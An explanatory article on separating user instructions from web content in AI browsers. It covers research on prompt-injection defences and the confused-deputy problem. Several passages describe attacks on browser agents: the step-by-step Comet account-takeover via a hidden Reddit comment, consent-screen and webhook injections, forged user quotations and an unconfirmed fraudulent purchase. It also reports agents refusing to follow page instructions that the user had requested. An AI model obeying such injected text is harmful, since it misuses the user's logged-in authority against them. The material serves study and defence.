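# Separating user instructions from web content in AI browsers

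## How an AI browser reads and acts, and the rules older browsers relied on

An AI browser is a web browser, or an extension to one, with a built-in language model, a program that takes text or images as input and writes text. The model reads the pages the user has open and answers questions about them. In many products it also follows links, fills in forms and puts goods in a basket. The user instructs it in ordinary language. Web pages also consist largely of ordinary language, much of it written by people neither the user nor the site's operator would vouch for, such as reviewers, commenters and advertisers. The model's context is everything it reads before it produces its next output, and in an AI browser this includes both the user's request and the text of the page. Separating user instructions from web content means making sure the browser follows only the user's instructions.

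Older browsers hardly faced this problem because they only displayed a page's words. The page's scripts could do harm, but browsers have strict rules for them.

### One task, round by round

A browser agent consists of a language model and the software that feeds it pages and carries out its choices. Most browser agents run an observe-act loop, which papers usually call ReAct. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) summarize it in a few lines of pseudocode in *Position: Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*. The agent observes the page, then asks the model for one action, given the goal, the history so far and the new observation. It executes the action, adds the observation and action to the history, and repeats until the task is done.

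Suppose a user has a shop's search results open and asks the agent to compare the top two laptops and put the lighter one in the basket. The software assembles the model's context from the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request, and the results page. The model replies with a single action, a click on the link to the first laptop. The software performs the click, and the browser loads the product page as it would if the user had clicked.

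In the second round, the context contains the request, a record of the first round, and the product page. The page lists the laptop's weight as 1.3 kilograms, along with forty customer reviews, a sponsored offer for a third laptop, and a row of recommendations. The model picks out the weight and chooses to go back. Two rounds later, it has found that the second laptop weighs 1.1 kilograms, and it clicks the button to add it to the basket. It then reads the basket page, checks that the right laptop is there, and tells the user the job is done.

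The user spoke only once, at the start. In every later round, the model read new text from the shop and its customers immediately before choosing its next action. According to *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), some agents keep every page they have read in the history, while others compress it to a short summary. A sentence from the first product page may therefore still be in the context when the model decides what to put in the basket.

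### The forms in which a page reaches the model

A browser turns a page's code into a tree of elements, the Document Object Model or DOM, and draws the screen from that tree. An agent can read the page at several points in this process. Vardanyan, who founded a browser-agent company, compares the options based on a year of running its product.

The crudest way for an AI browser to read a page is to give the model the DOM as text. This text is complete but bloated. In Vardanyan's example, a single form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" takes more than 100 lines of code, nearly all of it layout.

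Browsers also keep an accessibility tree, a stripped-down version of the page for screen readers that retains only each element's type and label. A snapshot of this tree reduces the same field to two short entries, a heading with the reference number 38 and a text box with the number 39. To fill in the field, the model outputs a command to type text into element 39. But many sites label their elements badly, and the model can't tell from the snapshot what an unlabeled button does. If a dialog box covers part of the page, the agent may also try to click on something underneath it.

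The third option is a screenshot, which shows the layout as a person sees it but leaves the model to work out where to click. A model working this way has trouble with small targets. When Vardanyan tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025, the browser behaved like a screenshot-driven agent and sometimes spent several minutes failing to pick a date from a calendar with cells 24 pixels wide. Vardanyan's product combines snapshots with selective screenshots.

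The choice also determines which words enter the context, and these can differ from the words the user sees. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven AI browsers in January and February 2026 and found that all of them read text the user had scrolled past or not yet reached. Atlas and Claude for Chrome also read elements that the page's code hides from view. Claude for Chrome, and Atlas in its agent mode, could read the characters in a password box that showed the user only dots. A screenshot would have contained the dots, so these two must have been reading the DOM or something close to it.

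None of the three forms reliably records who wrote what. In the snapshot of the laptop page, the manufacturer's specification and a stranger's review both appear as text with a role and a label. A "Customer reviews" heading gives the model a hint about who wrote the text below it, but a reviewer can type a heading too.

### Acting as the user

The model has a few basic actions. It can click an element, type into it, scroll, or navigate to a new address. It issues each action as a short structured command, which the agent's software carries out. The model usually submits a form by clicking its submit button. The effect of a command depends on the page. Piet and colleagues point out that a click at the same spot on the screen can open a product, complete a purchase or delete an item.

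The agent takes these actions in the user's logged-in session. When someone logs in to a shop, the site stores a small file, called a cookie, in the browser. The browser sends the cookie back with every later request to that site, which lets the shop identify whose basket it is. Requests from the agent's clicks carry the same cookie as requests from the user's, so the shop cannot easily tell them apart. All seven products that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested had access to pages as the logged-in user would see them, although Atlas in agent mode did so only after the user had switched that setting on. Much of an AI browser's usefulness comes from this access, since an agent without the user's logins could not check an order or answer an email.

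### Products that read and products that act

Some AI browsers do not act on web pages. At the time of those tests, Firefox's AI Mode did little more than offer a summary button, which pasted the page's text into a prompt that the user could see in the chat window. Brave's assistant, Leo, could not type into a page either. Such an assistant may give a wrong or slanted summary, but the user decides what to do about it. An agent that clicks and types can cause harm directly, and the large vendors have moved steadily towards such agents over the past year and a half.

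Perplexity, an AI search company, gave its browser Comet a limited release on July 9, 2025 and made it free to everyone that October, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Makes AI-Powered Browser Available to All at No Cost*. Cubbins (2026) reported in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason to abandon the browser* that by September 2026 the company had begun requiring paid credits for Comet's control of the browser.

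OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas for the Mac on October 21, 2025, and closed it less than ten months later (Notebookcheck, 2026). It announced the closure on July 9, 2026, with August 9 as the last day, and its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser no longer receives updates. Published tests of Atlas therefore describe a discontinued product. Its functions remain available in other OpenAI products. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser* lists a ChatGPT extension for Chrome, a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app that can log in to accounts, and a remote browser on OpenAI's servers. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI recommends the Chrome extension for tasks that need a session the user has already signed in to.

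Google added its agent to Chrome itself. Gemini, Google's model, could already answer questions about pages in Chrome when Google introduced auto browse, the function that acts on them, in late January 2026. Auto browse reached Android in May, and on December 3 Google extended it from its more expensive subscriptions to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India. In *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, McNeal (2026) relays a Google vice president's example of having the agent fill in a school-lottery form of more than ten pages. Usage limits are generous enough for daily work. Subscribers in India get 20 or 200 multi-step requests a day, depending on the plan, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Chrome can turn your desktop or Android device into an agentic AI machine*.

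Microsoft introduced Copilot Mode in its Edge browser on July 28, 2025. At first it mostly read pages, for example to compare the televisions in several open tabs. Features that could take actions followed in a limited US preview, according to a footnote in Microsoft's *Meet Copilot Mode in Edge* (2025). But when Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Copilot to type into a page a few months later, it replied that it could not. In May 2026 Microsoft dropped the separate mode and built its features into Edge. In November it made an agent that works across several websites generally available in Edge for Business, the edition for companies. According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft EdgeにAIエージェントの新機能、複数サイトにまたがる作業を自動化* (2026), this agent hands control back to the user for logins and payments and asks before sensitive steps.

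Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is an extension for an existing browser. In early 2026 it could click and type on request, and it was the only product Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested that could also run its own code inside a page.

### Origins, and a rule made for scripts

Browsers have long had to deal with hostile pages, and their main defence is the same-origin policy. An origin is the scheme, host name and port in a web address. The pages at https://bank.com/accounts and https://bank.com/help share an origin because only their paths differ. A page at https://attacker.com has a different origin because its host name differs, and so does one at http://bank.com because its scheme is http rather than https. The policy stops a page's scripts from reading or changing content from another origin unless the other site has explicitly allowed it.

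A user might be logged in to a bank in one tab and open an attacker's page in another. The browser runs the script on the attacker's page, as it would on any page. If that script could access the bank's tab, it could read the balance and account number without the password, because the user has already logged in. The browser compares the origins of the two pages and blocks access because they differ. If the attacker tries loading the bank's page in a frame inside their own page, the browser makes the same comparison between the frame and the page. The script can't read the bank's cookies either.

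The same user can copy the account number from the bank's tab and paste it into a form on the attacker's page, and the browser allows this. The information moves from one origin to another, as it would have in the blocked attack, but the policy restricts only scripts. Users have good reasons to move text between sites, such as copying a delivery address from an email into a shop's order form, so the browser lets them decide when it is appropriate.

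A browser agent works across sites the way a user does. It can read one tab and type into another, and the same-origin policy doesn't apply because no site's script has touched another site's content. Some access of this kind is hard to avoid, since comparing prices at two shops means reading two origins, but products differ widely in how much they permit.

The policy helps even less within a single page. The shop's price and a stranger's review of the laptop come from the same origin, so the browser treats them alike. This was safe enough while sites stripped scripts from the reviews they published, leaving only text.

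### Instructions in the page

Text can do harm when a model reads it to decide what to do. One of the forty reviews on the laptop page might contain a sentence telling AI agents that the task now requires adding the sponsored laptop to the basket, or that they should open the user's account settings first. If the model acts on that sentence, the reviewer has controlled what a browser does while it is logged in as someone else. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that a model will read while working for another person. Here, the attacker only needs to be able to post a review, and doesn't need access to the user's computer or the shop's servers.

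The word "indirect" distinguishes this attack from one in which a user types a manipulative prompt into a chatbot. The term also excludes ordinary deception. Piet and colleagues include in their threat model a review that gets the agent to ignore the user's budget, but exclude a batch of fake praise for a second-rate product because it could fool a human shopper too.

Kai Greshake and colleagues described the attack in 2023 in *Not What You've Signed Up For*, two years before Comet and Atlas came out. Piet and colleagues credit that paper as an early statement of the problem. It covered applications built on language models in general. AI browsers have since proved unusually exposed to the attack, because they read pages full of strangers' text while having access to the user's logins.

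Leaving out text written by strangers would often defeat the purpose, because a user who asks which laptop has better reviews needs an agent that reads reviews. The same-origin policy does not distinguish between pieces of text within a page, and the model has no dependable way to do so either. This leaves open the problem of how to keep the user's words separate from the page's.

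## Why the model cannot reliably tell the user's words from the page's words

The software around the model can identify roughly where each piece of the context came from. But the model accepts a single text, so the software has to join the pieces. The table shows a simplified input for one of the laptop pages, with a hostile review among the product details.

| Part | What the software knows about its source | What the model receives |
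|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The browser's vendor wrote them | A marker that opens a system message, then: You help the user browse the web. |
| Request | The user typed it into the chat panel | A marker that opens a user message, then: Put the lighter of the top two laptops in the basket. |
| Product details | They came from https://shop.example | A marker that opens a tool result, then: heading "Laptop A", text "Weight: 1.3 kg" |
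| Review | It came from https://shop.example | Text "Customer review: Great screen", then a sentence telling AI agents to add the sponsored laptop too |
| Button | It came from https://shop.example | Button "Add to basket", number 41 |

The model receives only the right-hand column, read from top to bottom. The software first cuts this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) points out that a token gets the same embedding whoever wrote it. An "add" in the review therefore starts out identical to an "add" in the user's request. The model then combines each token with information from earlier ones, so it can pick up that this "add" comes after the words "Customer review". The input has no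 separate field for the author, so the model has to infer who wrote the text from clues like these.

Some clues about who wrote a piece of text disappear before the model reads it. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop page whose code puts a customer's text in its own element. The accessibility snapshot merges that text and the shop's label "Latest review" into a single line.

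### Role markers and delimiters

The markers in the table are the most explicit clue. Vendors train chat models on conversations in a format called a chat template, in which special tokens open and close each message and name its role, usually system, user, assistant or tool. Some researchers add a role for outside text. The template in *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) encloses the user's request in one pair of markers and the untrusted data in another, and a final marker opens the model's reply. Developers also mark off passages with delimiters, which are ordinary text such as quotation marks or tags.

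Firefox's "Summarize page" button, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested, uses delimiters to mark web content. The button generates a first-person prompt ("I'm on page") that describes the page's text as selected by the user. The prompt puts the page's title in "tabTitle" tags and its text in "selection" tags, then asks for a summary "using precise and concise language" and gives some formatting instructions. Mozilla wrote the request in the user's voice, the site supplied the title and text, and the user only clicked a button. In the test, nobody had selected anything, so the "selection" was the text of the whole outer page. A site's author could also type a closing "selection" tag into the page. Unless Firefox removed it, the model would have no reliable way to tell which of the two closing tags was real.

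The browser enforces the same-origin policy with a fixed check, but no comparable check applies when a model reads a sentence inside a tool result. Training has made the model less likely to act on that sentence, but other features of the text also affect what it does.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how strongly features other than role markers affect the role a model assigns to text. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five different roles, then trained a simple classifier to recognize the role from the model's internal activations. Because only the markers differed, the classifier could learn only their effect. The researchers then relabelled real user messages as tool output. If the markers had determined how the model represented the text's role, the classifier should have reported a tool.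 But because the messages were written like a user's, it still put the probability of "user" at 76–88% on average across four open models, and never put "tool" above 20%.

The same team then hid a command to upload a secret file in web pages and varied only the words around it. Some versions stated that the following text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the command registered least as user text, and 70% where it registered most. Software can strip marker tokens from a page, which stops an attacker from forging them exactly, but in this test a plain sentence was often enough. The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

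An instruction's position also affects whether a model follows it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models pairs of conflicting instructions and changed only how each instruction arrived. When both were in one message, the models followed the first in 72–95% of the replies that followed either. When they were in separate messages, that share was only 23–63%. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model favoured an operator's policy less often when it was placed first in the system message than when the same words were placed first in a labelled user message, although a system message is supposed to outrank a user's. Firefox's template puts the page's text before the request, in the position that these models favoured within a single message. Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran the template with Claude, which Laddha and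 colleagues did not test, so whether the order matters there is unknown.

### Why databases could solve a similar problem

Web developers have dealt with mixed commands and data before. An online shop might paste whatever a visitor types in the search box into a command written in SQL, a language many databases use. If the text contains a quotation mark, the database may treat it as the end of the search term and run the rest of the text as part of the command. Attackers have used this trick, called SQL injection, to read and alter entire databases.

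A parameterised query solves this problem. The developer writes the command with a placeholder for the search term and passes the term to the database separately. The database determines the command's structure from the developer's text alone, so it treats a quotation mark in the search term as one more character to look for, and no choice of characters can turn the term into a command.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous and that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. A database handles commands and data differently, so a developer can keep them apart. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", which the model predicts from all the text so far. Developers can mark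 some of that text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but the model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. The post recommends that designers assume the model can be confused and use safeguards that don't depend on a model to limit what it can do.

He slightly overstates the problem by suggesting that the model makes no distinction at all. Ye and colleagues could read roles from a model's activations, so some distinction exists, though it is easy to override. The comparison is also flawed because a database can search for a term without interpreting it, but a placeholder for the reviews would keep them from affecting any of the model's decisions, including those the user wanted them to affect.

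### Measuring the separation

In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) gave the first formal measure of how well a model separates instructions from data. They treat a model *g* as having two inputs, one for each. For a task *s*, data *d* and an extra instruction *x*, called a probe, they compare the model's behaviour when the probe is among the data, *g(s, x + d)*, with its behaviour when the probe is among the instructions, *g(s + x, d)*. The separation score is the average difference between the two. A model that joined its inputs and ignored the boundary would score zero.

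Researchers can't compute that difference directly for a commercial model, so the team built a test called SEP with 9,160 items. In one item, the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a failed product launch, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. The answer, "murder", is unlikely to appear in a sentiment analysis unless the model has answered the question. The practical score is based on the items where the answer word appears when the probe is given as an instruction. It is the share of those items where the word does not appear when the probe is given as data.

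Nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% on a test of whether they treat questions inside data as text instead of answering them. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, so it answered nearly four in five of those questions. A prompt that put the task and the data in separate tags and forbade following instructions in the data raised its score to 95.3%, although hundreds of failures remained. Further training raised the average score of seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but they then carried out only 50.0% of the test questions that really were instructions, down from 67.8%.

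These figures are for models that vendors have long since replaced. The test was also harder for these models because it placed the data in the user's message, where vendors had trained them to expect instructions. GPT-4 helped write the test items, which may have inflated its best result.

A newer paper, *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between a system message and a user, and between a user and the output of a tool, where an agent would meet an intruding instruction. On average, the models upheld the system message in 84.6% of its conflicts with the user, but upheld the user's request in only 69.6% of its conflicts with tool output. Overall scores varied widely depending on the model, from 32.9% to 97.8%. Several models were better at refusing forbidden actions than at ignoring instructions to change the language or the facts of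 a reply. However, the benchmark builds its scenarios from fixed templates, while a real attacker can keep rewording a page until the attack works.

Peng and colleagues tested against that kind of attacker. They used SEP again, but trained a separate model to write injections against each model they tested, and counted an attack as successful if any of ten attempts worked. They found SEP's word matching unreliable, so they also required two AI judges to agree, three times each, that the model had followed the injection. An undefended version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B followed the injection on 97.9% of items. An earlier training defence, Meta-SecAlign, had cut the success of prewritten attacks from 99.4% to 28.9%, but the trained attacker still succeeded on 94.0% of items. Peng and colleagues' own training method reduced the trained attacker's success rate to 9.0%, which shows that high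 failure rates are not a fixed property of language models.

Models also mix up sources when nobody is attacking them. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, studied the reverse mistake, where a model takes the user's words for part of a document. They pasted a text into a message, asked for an edit, and typed a casual remark on the line below. All 20 models sometimes worked the remark into the edited text, in 7.7% to 66.7% of cases. A blank line before the remark didn't help. Markers around the pasted text cut the rate from 19.0% to 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, from 29.3% to 3.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 32.0% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6-sol. Adding an instruction to leave out everything beyond the markers cut all three rates to zero. Delimiters are evidently useful hints when the text between them is harmless, but a web page may contain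 text written to defeat them.

### Several authors on one page

Even a model that could perfectly separate the user's message from the page would still have to decide how far to believe each part of the page. On a shopping site, the "Add to basket" button shares an origin with a stranger's review, and perhaps with the last digits of the user's saved card. If the agent trusts the whole origin, a review can set off a purchase. An agent that distrusts the whole origin can't rely on the button's label either, and has to ask the user before every step that matters. *SPIDES* (Zverev et al.) describes this dilemma and adds that a single rule for who may read an origin's data fails in the same way. An agent might copy the user's account details into a public comment on the shop's own site without the data leaving the origin.

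Only the site's operator knows who wrote each element of a page, unless the site labels the elements for the browser. An advertisement in a frame is easier to attribute because it usually has its own origin, but in webmail the service's buttons, a friend's email and a fraudster's email all come from the same origin.

Users also have good reasons to ask an agent to follow a page's instructions, such as a manufacturer's setup guide or a shop's steps for returning a parcel. Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked several browsers to do what a page instructed, as a crude stand-in for an injection. Atlas in agent mode complied. Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini refused, and one of them cited a rule against following instructions embedded in web content. The refusal would stop a hostile page, but here the user had asked the agent to follow the page, and the same rule would prevent it from following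 the setup guide.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that separating instructions from data misses much of the problem. In one example, an email requests a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The email need not contain any instruction to the agent, but the agent still has to judge whether the approval is real. Ignoring all such claims would delay genuine refunds, while accepting them all would mean paying refunds that nobody approved.

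Another experiment tested how a model handles claims about the user. The user had authorized an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read messages but not to send them. A second copy of the model wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message, and revised them after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Most often it forged an earlier message from the user and placed it in a quoted thread. In one case the assistant called the plain version of an email a prompt injection, then accepted the forged quotation in a later version as something the user had "explicitly stated". A marker around the email would correctly label it as outside content, but could not show whether the quotation in it was genuine.

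From this, the paper derives a limit that applies to any agent. If a situation with a true approval and one with a forgery look identical to the agent after all its checks, any policy must act with the same probability in both, so making fraud less likely also makes the agent refuse more honest requests. The proof does not establish that such pairs always exist. A bank's signed confirmation, or a question to the user, could let the agent tell the two apart.

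### Whether any model could do it

In August 2025 the browser company Brave described an attack on the Comet browser that started from a comment on a Reddit page. Its post, *Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib), advised browsers to separate the user's instructions clearly from the website's contents when sending both to the model. Simon Willison, a developer who had been writing about prompt injection for nearly three years, replied in a post also titled *Agentic Browser Security* (2025) that this is not easy. Both kinds of text end up in the same stream of tokens, he objects, and despite many attempts nobody had shown a convincing way to tell them apart. Brave's post now also warns that once a model has read both, its output is potentially unsafe, which brings it close to Willison's position.

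Willison was describing the state of the art, and the measurements from 2026 mostly support his description. Even Peng and colleagues' 9.0% would be poor protection for a browser that is logged in to a bank. The evidence is much weaker for the stronger claim, also common, that the architecture of language models makes reliable separation impossible. As Zverev and colleagues say of their own results, experiments can't prove that existing techniques will never work.

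Pant and colleagues offer a proof that no mechanism inside a model that uses untrusted text can guarantee correct behaviour on every input. They consider someone who sees one internal representation, equally likely to come from trusted or untrusted text, and guesses which it was. The best possible guesser is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV), where TV measures how far the two distributions of representations differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Any overlap therefore means some errors. Untrusted text also has to enter the computation that selects the model's actions, or the model could not use it. Finally, training covers a finite number of wordings, while an attacker can choose from an unlimited number.

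The lack of a guarantee is a real limitation, but a model might still behave correctly on wordings it never saw in training, even if nobody can certify it in advance. The overlap is obvious for single words, but it is an assumption for the later stages of computation. The whole sequence can also hold more information than any one representation in it. If the software strips marker tokens out of page text, a few lines of ordinary code could identify which words came from the page. The difficulty is getting the model to act on that information consistently.

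The theorem also concerns a somewhat different property, that two wordings with the same meaning lead to the same decisions about refusals and tools. A model could have this property and still obey every injection, or obey none and lack it because it refuses some harmless requests only in certain wordings. In the paper's own trial, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused all five injected requests.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves another limited result, about filters that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. If a filter leaves every safe prompt unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it must also leave unchanged some prompt on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Under further conditions, some unsafe prompts near that boundary also get through the filter. The result does not cover filters that block some prompts or changes to the model itself.

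Pant and colleagues list the designs their theorem does not cover. Some would require a different kind of model, such as one that processes trusted and untrusted text separately. *ASIDE* (2025) takes a step in this direction by treating instructions and data differently within the architecture. Another design leaves the model unchanged and has a separate program decide which actions to allow. This fits an AI browser well because the model only writes commands, so the program can check them before the browser's software carries them out.

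## How injected text borrows the user's authority

Someone who posts a review on a shopping site can't change another user's basket, but an agent reading the review for that user can, because it works in the user's logged-in session. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, meaning that it holds authority from one party and another party leads it into using that authority for their own ends. The name comes from an incident on a timesharing computer in the 1970s.

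### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story, which he calls nearly true, about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and tell it which file to write debugging output to.

Tymshare's staff wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT in the compiler's directory, SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to every file in SYSX, including the billing information file, BILL.

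A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler had a licence to write to SYSX, the directory that held the billing file, so the operating system let it open the file for writing, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

Hardy struggles to say what the programmers should have done differently. If the compiler had refused every file in another directory, it would have blocked customers who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing everything in SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to it, and refusing only BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became dangerous only when the compiler received its licence. The compiler then had two sources of authority, the licence for its statistics and the customer's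 permissions for the debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which one to use.

The first fix was a new system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. The compiler could then have requested BILL on the customer's authority, and the operating system would have refused. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, including some unrelated to files.

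### Permission that travels with the request

The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone entitled to enter. People there never have to think about which right they are using, so they can easily use their own rights when running an errand for somebody else.

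Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT from the start and use it to write the statistics. A customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, and the compiler would use that capability to write the output. Customers had no capability for BILL, so they could not have directed the compiler to write to it.

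A badly written program can misuse its authority even if it uses capabilities. Miller and colleagues point out that someone with a ring of keys can try each one until the door opens, and so use a key for a purpose its owner never intended. A deputy therefore has to keep track of what each capability is for.

### Forged requests and secret tokens

Web browsers had the same problem long before they contained language models. A browser attaches a site's cookies to requests for that site, and traditionally it did so even when another site's page caused the request. An attacker's page could therefore use a script to submit a form to the user's bank. The bank would receive the user's cookie along with an order to transfer money. The same-origin policy would stop the script from reading the bank's reply, but by then the bank might have made the transfer.

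This attack is called cross-site request forgery (CSRF). *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) estimated that an attacker could get everything needed, including a domain name and a certificate, for $10. On some sites, the attacker only had to post a forum image whose address triggered an action when a reader's browser tried to load it. *Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection* (Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues) describes the browser in these attacks as a confused deputy and the cookies as its ambient authority.

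The usual fix is a secret token. The bank puts a hard-to-guess value, tied to the user's session, into its own transfer form and checks the value when a form comes back. The attacker's page can still make the browser send the cookie, but it can't read the token from the bank's page, so the forged form fails the check. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* interprets this as a move from ambient to explicit authority, because whoever makes the request now has to supply the permission with it. The token works somewhat like one of Hardy's capabilities. However, Barth and colleagues found that developers often forgot to protect the login form.

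Clickjacking exploited the same weakness without forging anything. The attacker laid an invisible copy of a real page over a game, so a user who thought they were playing clicked a real button on a site where they were logged in. *ACLs Don't* (2009) traces both attacks to a flaw in access lists, which record who may use each resource. When more than two parties are involved, information needed for the right decision gets lost as messages pass between them. The bank receives its customer's cookie but no record that a third party designed the request.

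### The agent in the deputy's place

In an AI browser, the deputy is the browser agent, and the authority is the user's. What confuses it is text.

| | Tymshare's compiler | Browser in a forged request | AI browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority the deputy holds | Licence to write in SYSX | The user's cookies | The user's logged-in sessions |
| Who misdirects it | A customer | The author of a hostile page | Anyone whose text the agent reads |
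| What that person supplies | A file name | A complete request | A sentence |
| Repair | A capability for the output file | A secret token in the real form | No general repair so far |

The agent already works in the user's logged-in sessions, so the attacker doesn't have to steal a password or a cookie. *Mind the Web* (2025) points out that the agent can also use the browser's autofill to log in to other sites.

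The web's earlier defenses do little against injected instructions. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) notes that an agent opens the site's real page and submits its real form, so the request carries a valid token. Sites prevent clickjacking by forbidding other pages to display them in a frame, but the agent visits the page directly. The bank could check for a difference between the forged request of 2008 and a genuine one, but the agent's request may be identical to one the user would have sent.

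### The Comet demonstration

Brave's researchers showed how far this borrowed authority could reach in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. In the demonstration in Brave's post, the attacker had written a comment under a Reddit post and hidden its instructions behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until the reader clicks on it. The attack then ran as follows:

1. The user opened the Reddit post and clicked Comet's button for summarizing the page.
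2. Comet passed the page's text to its model, including the hidden comment, and the model followed the comment's instructions.
3. The agent opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there.
4. It went to a Perplexity login page and entered that address, which made Perplexity email the user a one-time code. The web address had an extra dot after the domain name, so the browser treated it as a different site and the user's existing login did not apply.
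5. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
6. It replied to the Reddit comment with the email address and the code.

The attacker could now read both on Reddit and use them to take over the Perplexity account. The user had done nothing after clicking the button.

A one-time code is supposed to prove that the person logging in can read the account owner's email. The attacker had no access to the user's mailbox, but the agent did, and its requests to Perplexity and Gmail looked as if the user had sent them. The user had asked only for a summary of a Reddit page, which does not require mailbox access. Brave therefore recommended keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing and asking the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email.

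Brave reported the flaw on July 25, 2025, just over two weeks after Comet's limited release. By Brave's account, Perplexity acknowledged the report and made a first fix on July 27. Brave tested the fix the next day, found it incomplete and sent Perplexity more details. On August 11 Brave told Perplexity that it would publish in a week, and on August 13 its final test suggested that the attack no longer worked. Brave published on August 20. It later added to the post that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully blocked this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported the problem again.

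Brave makes a competing browser and was building a similar agent for it, so it had a stake in the comparison. But Brave named each step and site in its demonstration, and by its account Perplexity tried to fix the problem and did not deny it. The first fix failed, which suggests that blocking one version of the attack was easier than removing the underlying weakness.

### What permission to click allows

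An obvious precaution is to limit which actions the agent may take. This works fairly well for an assistant with specialized tools. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) give the example of an email tool that takes a recipient, a subject and a text. A rule can allow messages to colleagues and block all others, because the command itself contains the recipient.

The same click command from a browser agent may open a product or buy it, depending on the page. An agent needs permission to click on a shop's site to open a product page, but that permission also lets it do nearly anything the user could do there with a mouse. Foerster and colleagues conclude that rules like those that protect email tools are difficult to apply to clicks, which have no fixed meaning.

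The software could try to work out what each button does before allowing the click. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, explains why this is difficult. A page's code can turn a plain block of text into a button, and a script can control what happens when someone clicks it. A form can also contain hidden fields that don't appear in the accessibility tree but are sent to the site with the rest of the form.

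Websites and browsers also treat a click as evidence that a person has seen the page and made a decision. Browsers block some operations, such as opening pop-up windows, until the user has interacted with the page. An agent's click can satisfy this check even if no one has looked at the page. Iqbal cites a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds without asking for confirmation. The shop might have fooled a person too, but they would have had a last chance to notice the fraud while entering the card number.

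Hossen tested a click that only the account holder is supposed to make. When an outside application requests access to an account, the service shows a consent screen with an approval button. In the experiment, the user asked only for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on that page described approving such a request as a step that was holding up the work. A second scenario involved webhooks, which are addresses where a service sends an account's events as they occur. The user asked the agent to finish any setup tasks listed in a guide, and the guide supplied an address outside the company.

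The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. Without a defence, they completed the unauthorized action in all 73 attack runs. When a harmless note replaced the hostile one, they attempted it in none of 92 runs. Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorize an approval, but 7 of 10 consent attacks still succeeded. With the same instruction, only 1 of 10 succeeded on another version of the pages, which labelled the parties involved. Some real services would ask for a password or a second confirmation at the approval step, but the test server did not.

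### Changing the task or changing its values

Attackers can use a confused agent in two ways. In control-flow hijacking, they make it take actions outside the user's task. Piet and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to summarize a product's reviews, but follows an instruction in one of them and puts something in the basket. They compare this to arbitrary code execution, one of the most serious failures in conventional software, where an attacker can run any commands on someone else's machine. The Comet attack was control-flow hijacking, since nothing the agent did after reading the comment was part of summarizing a page.

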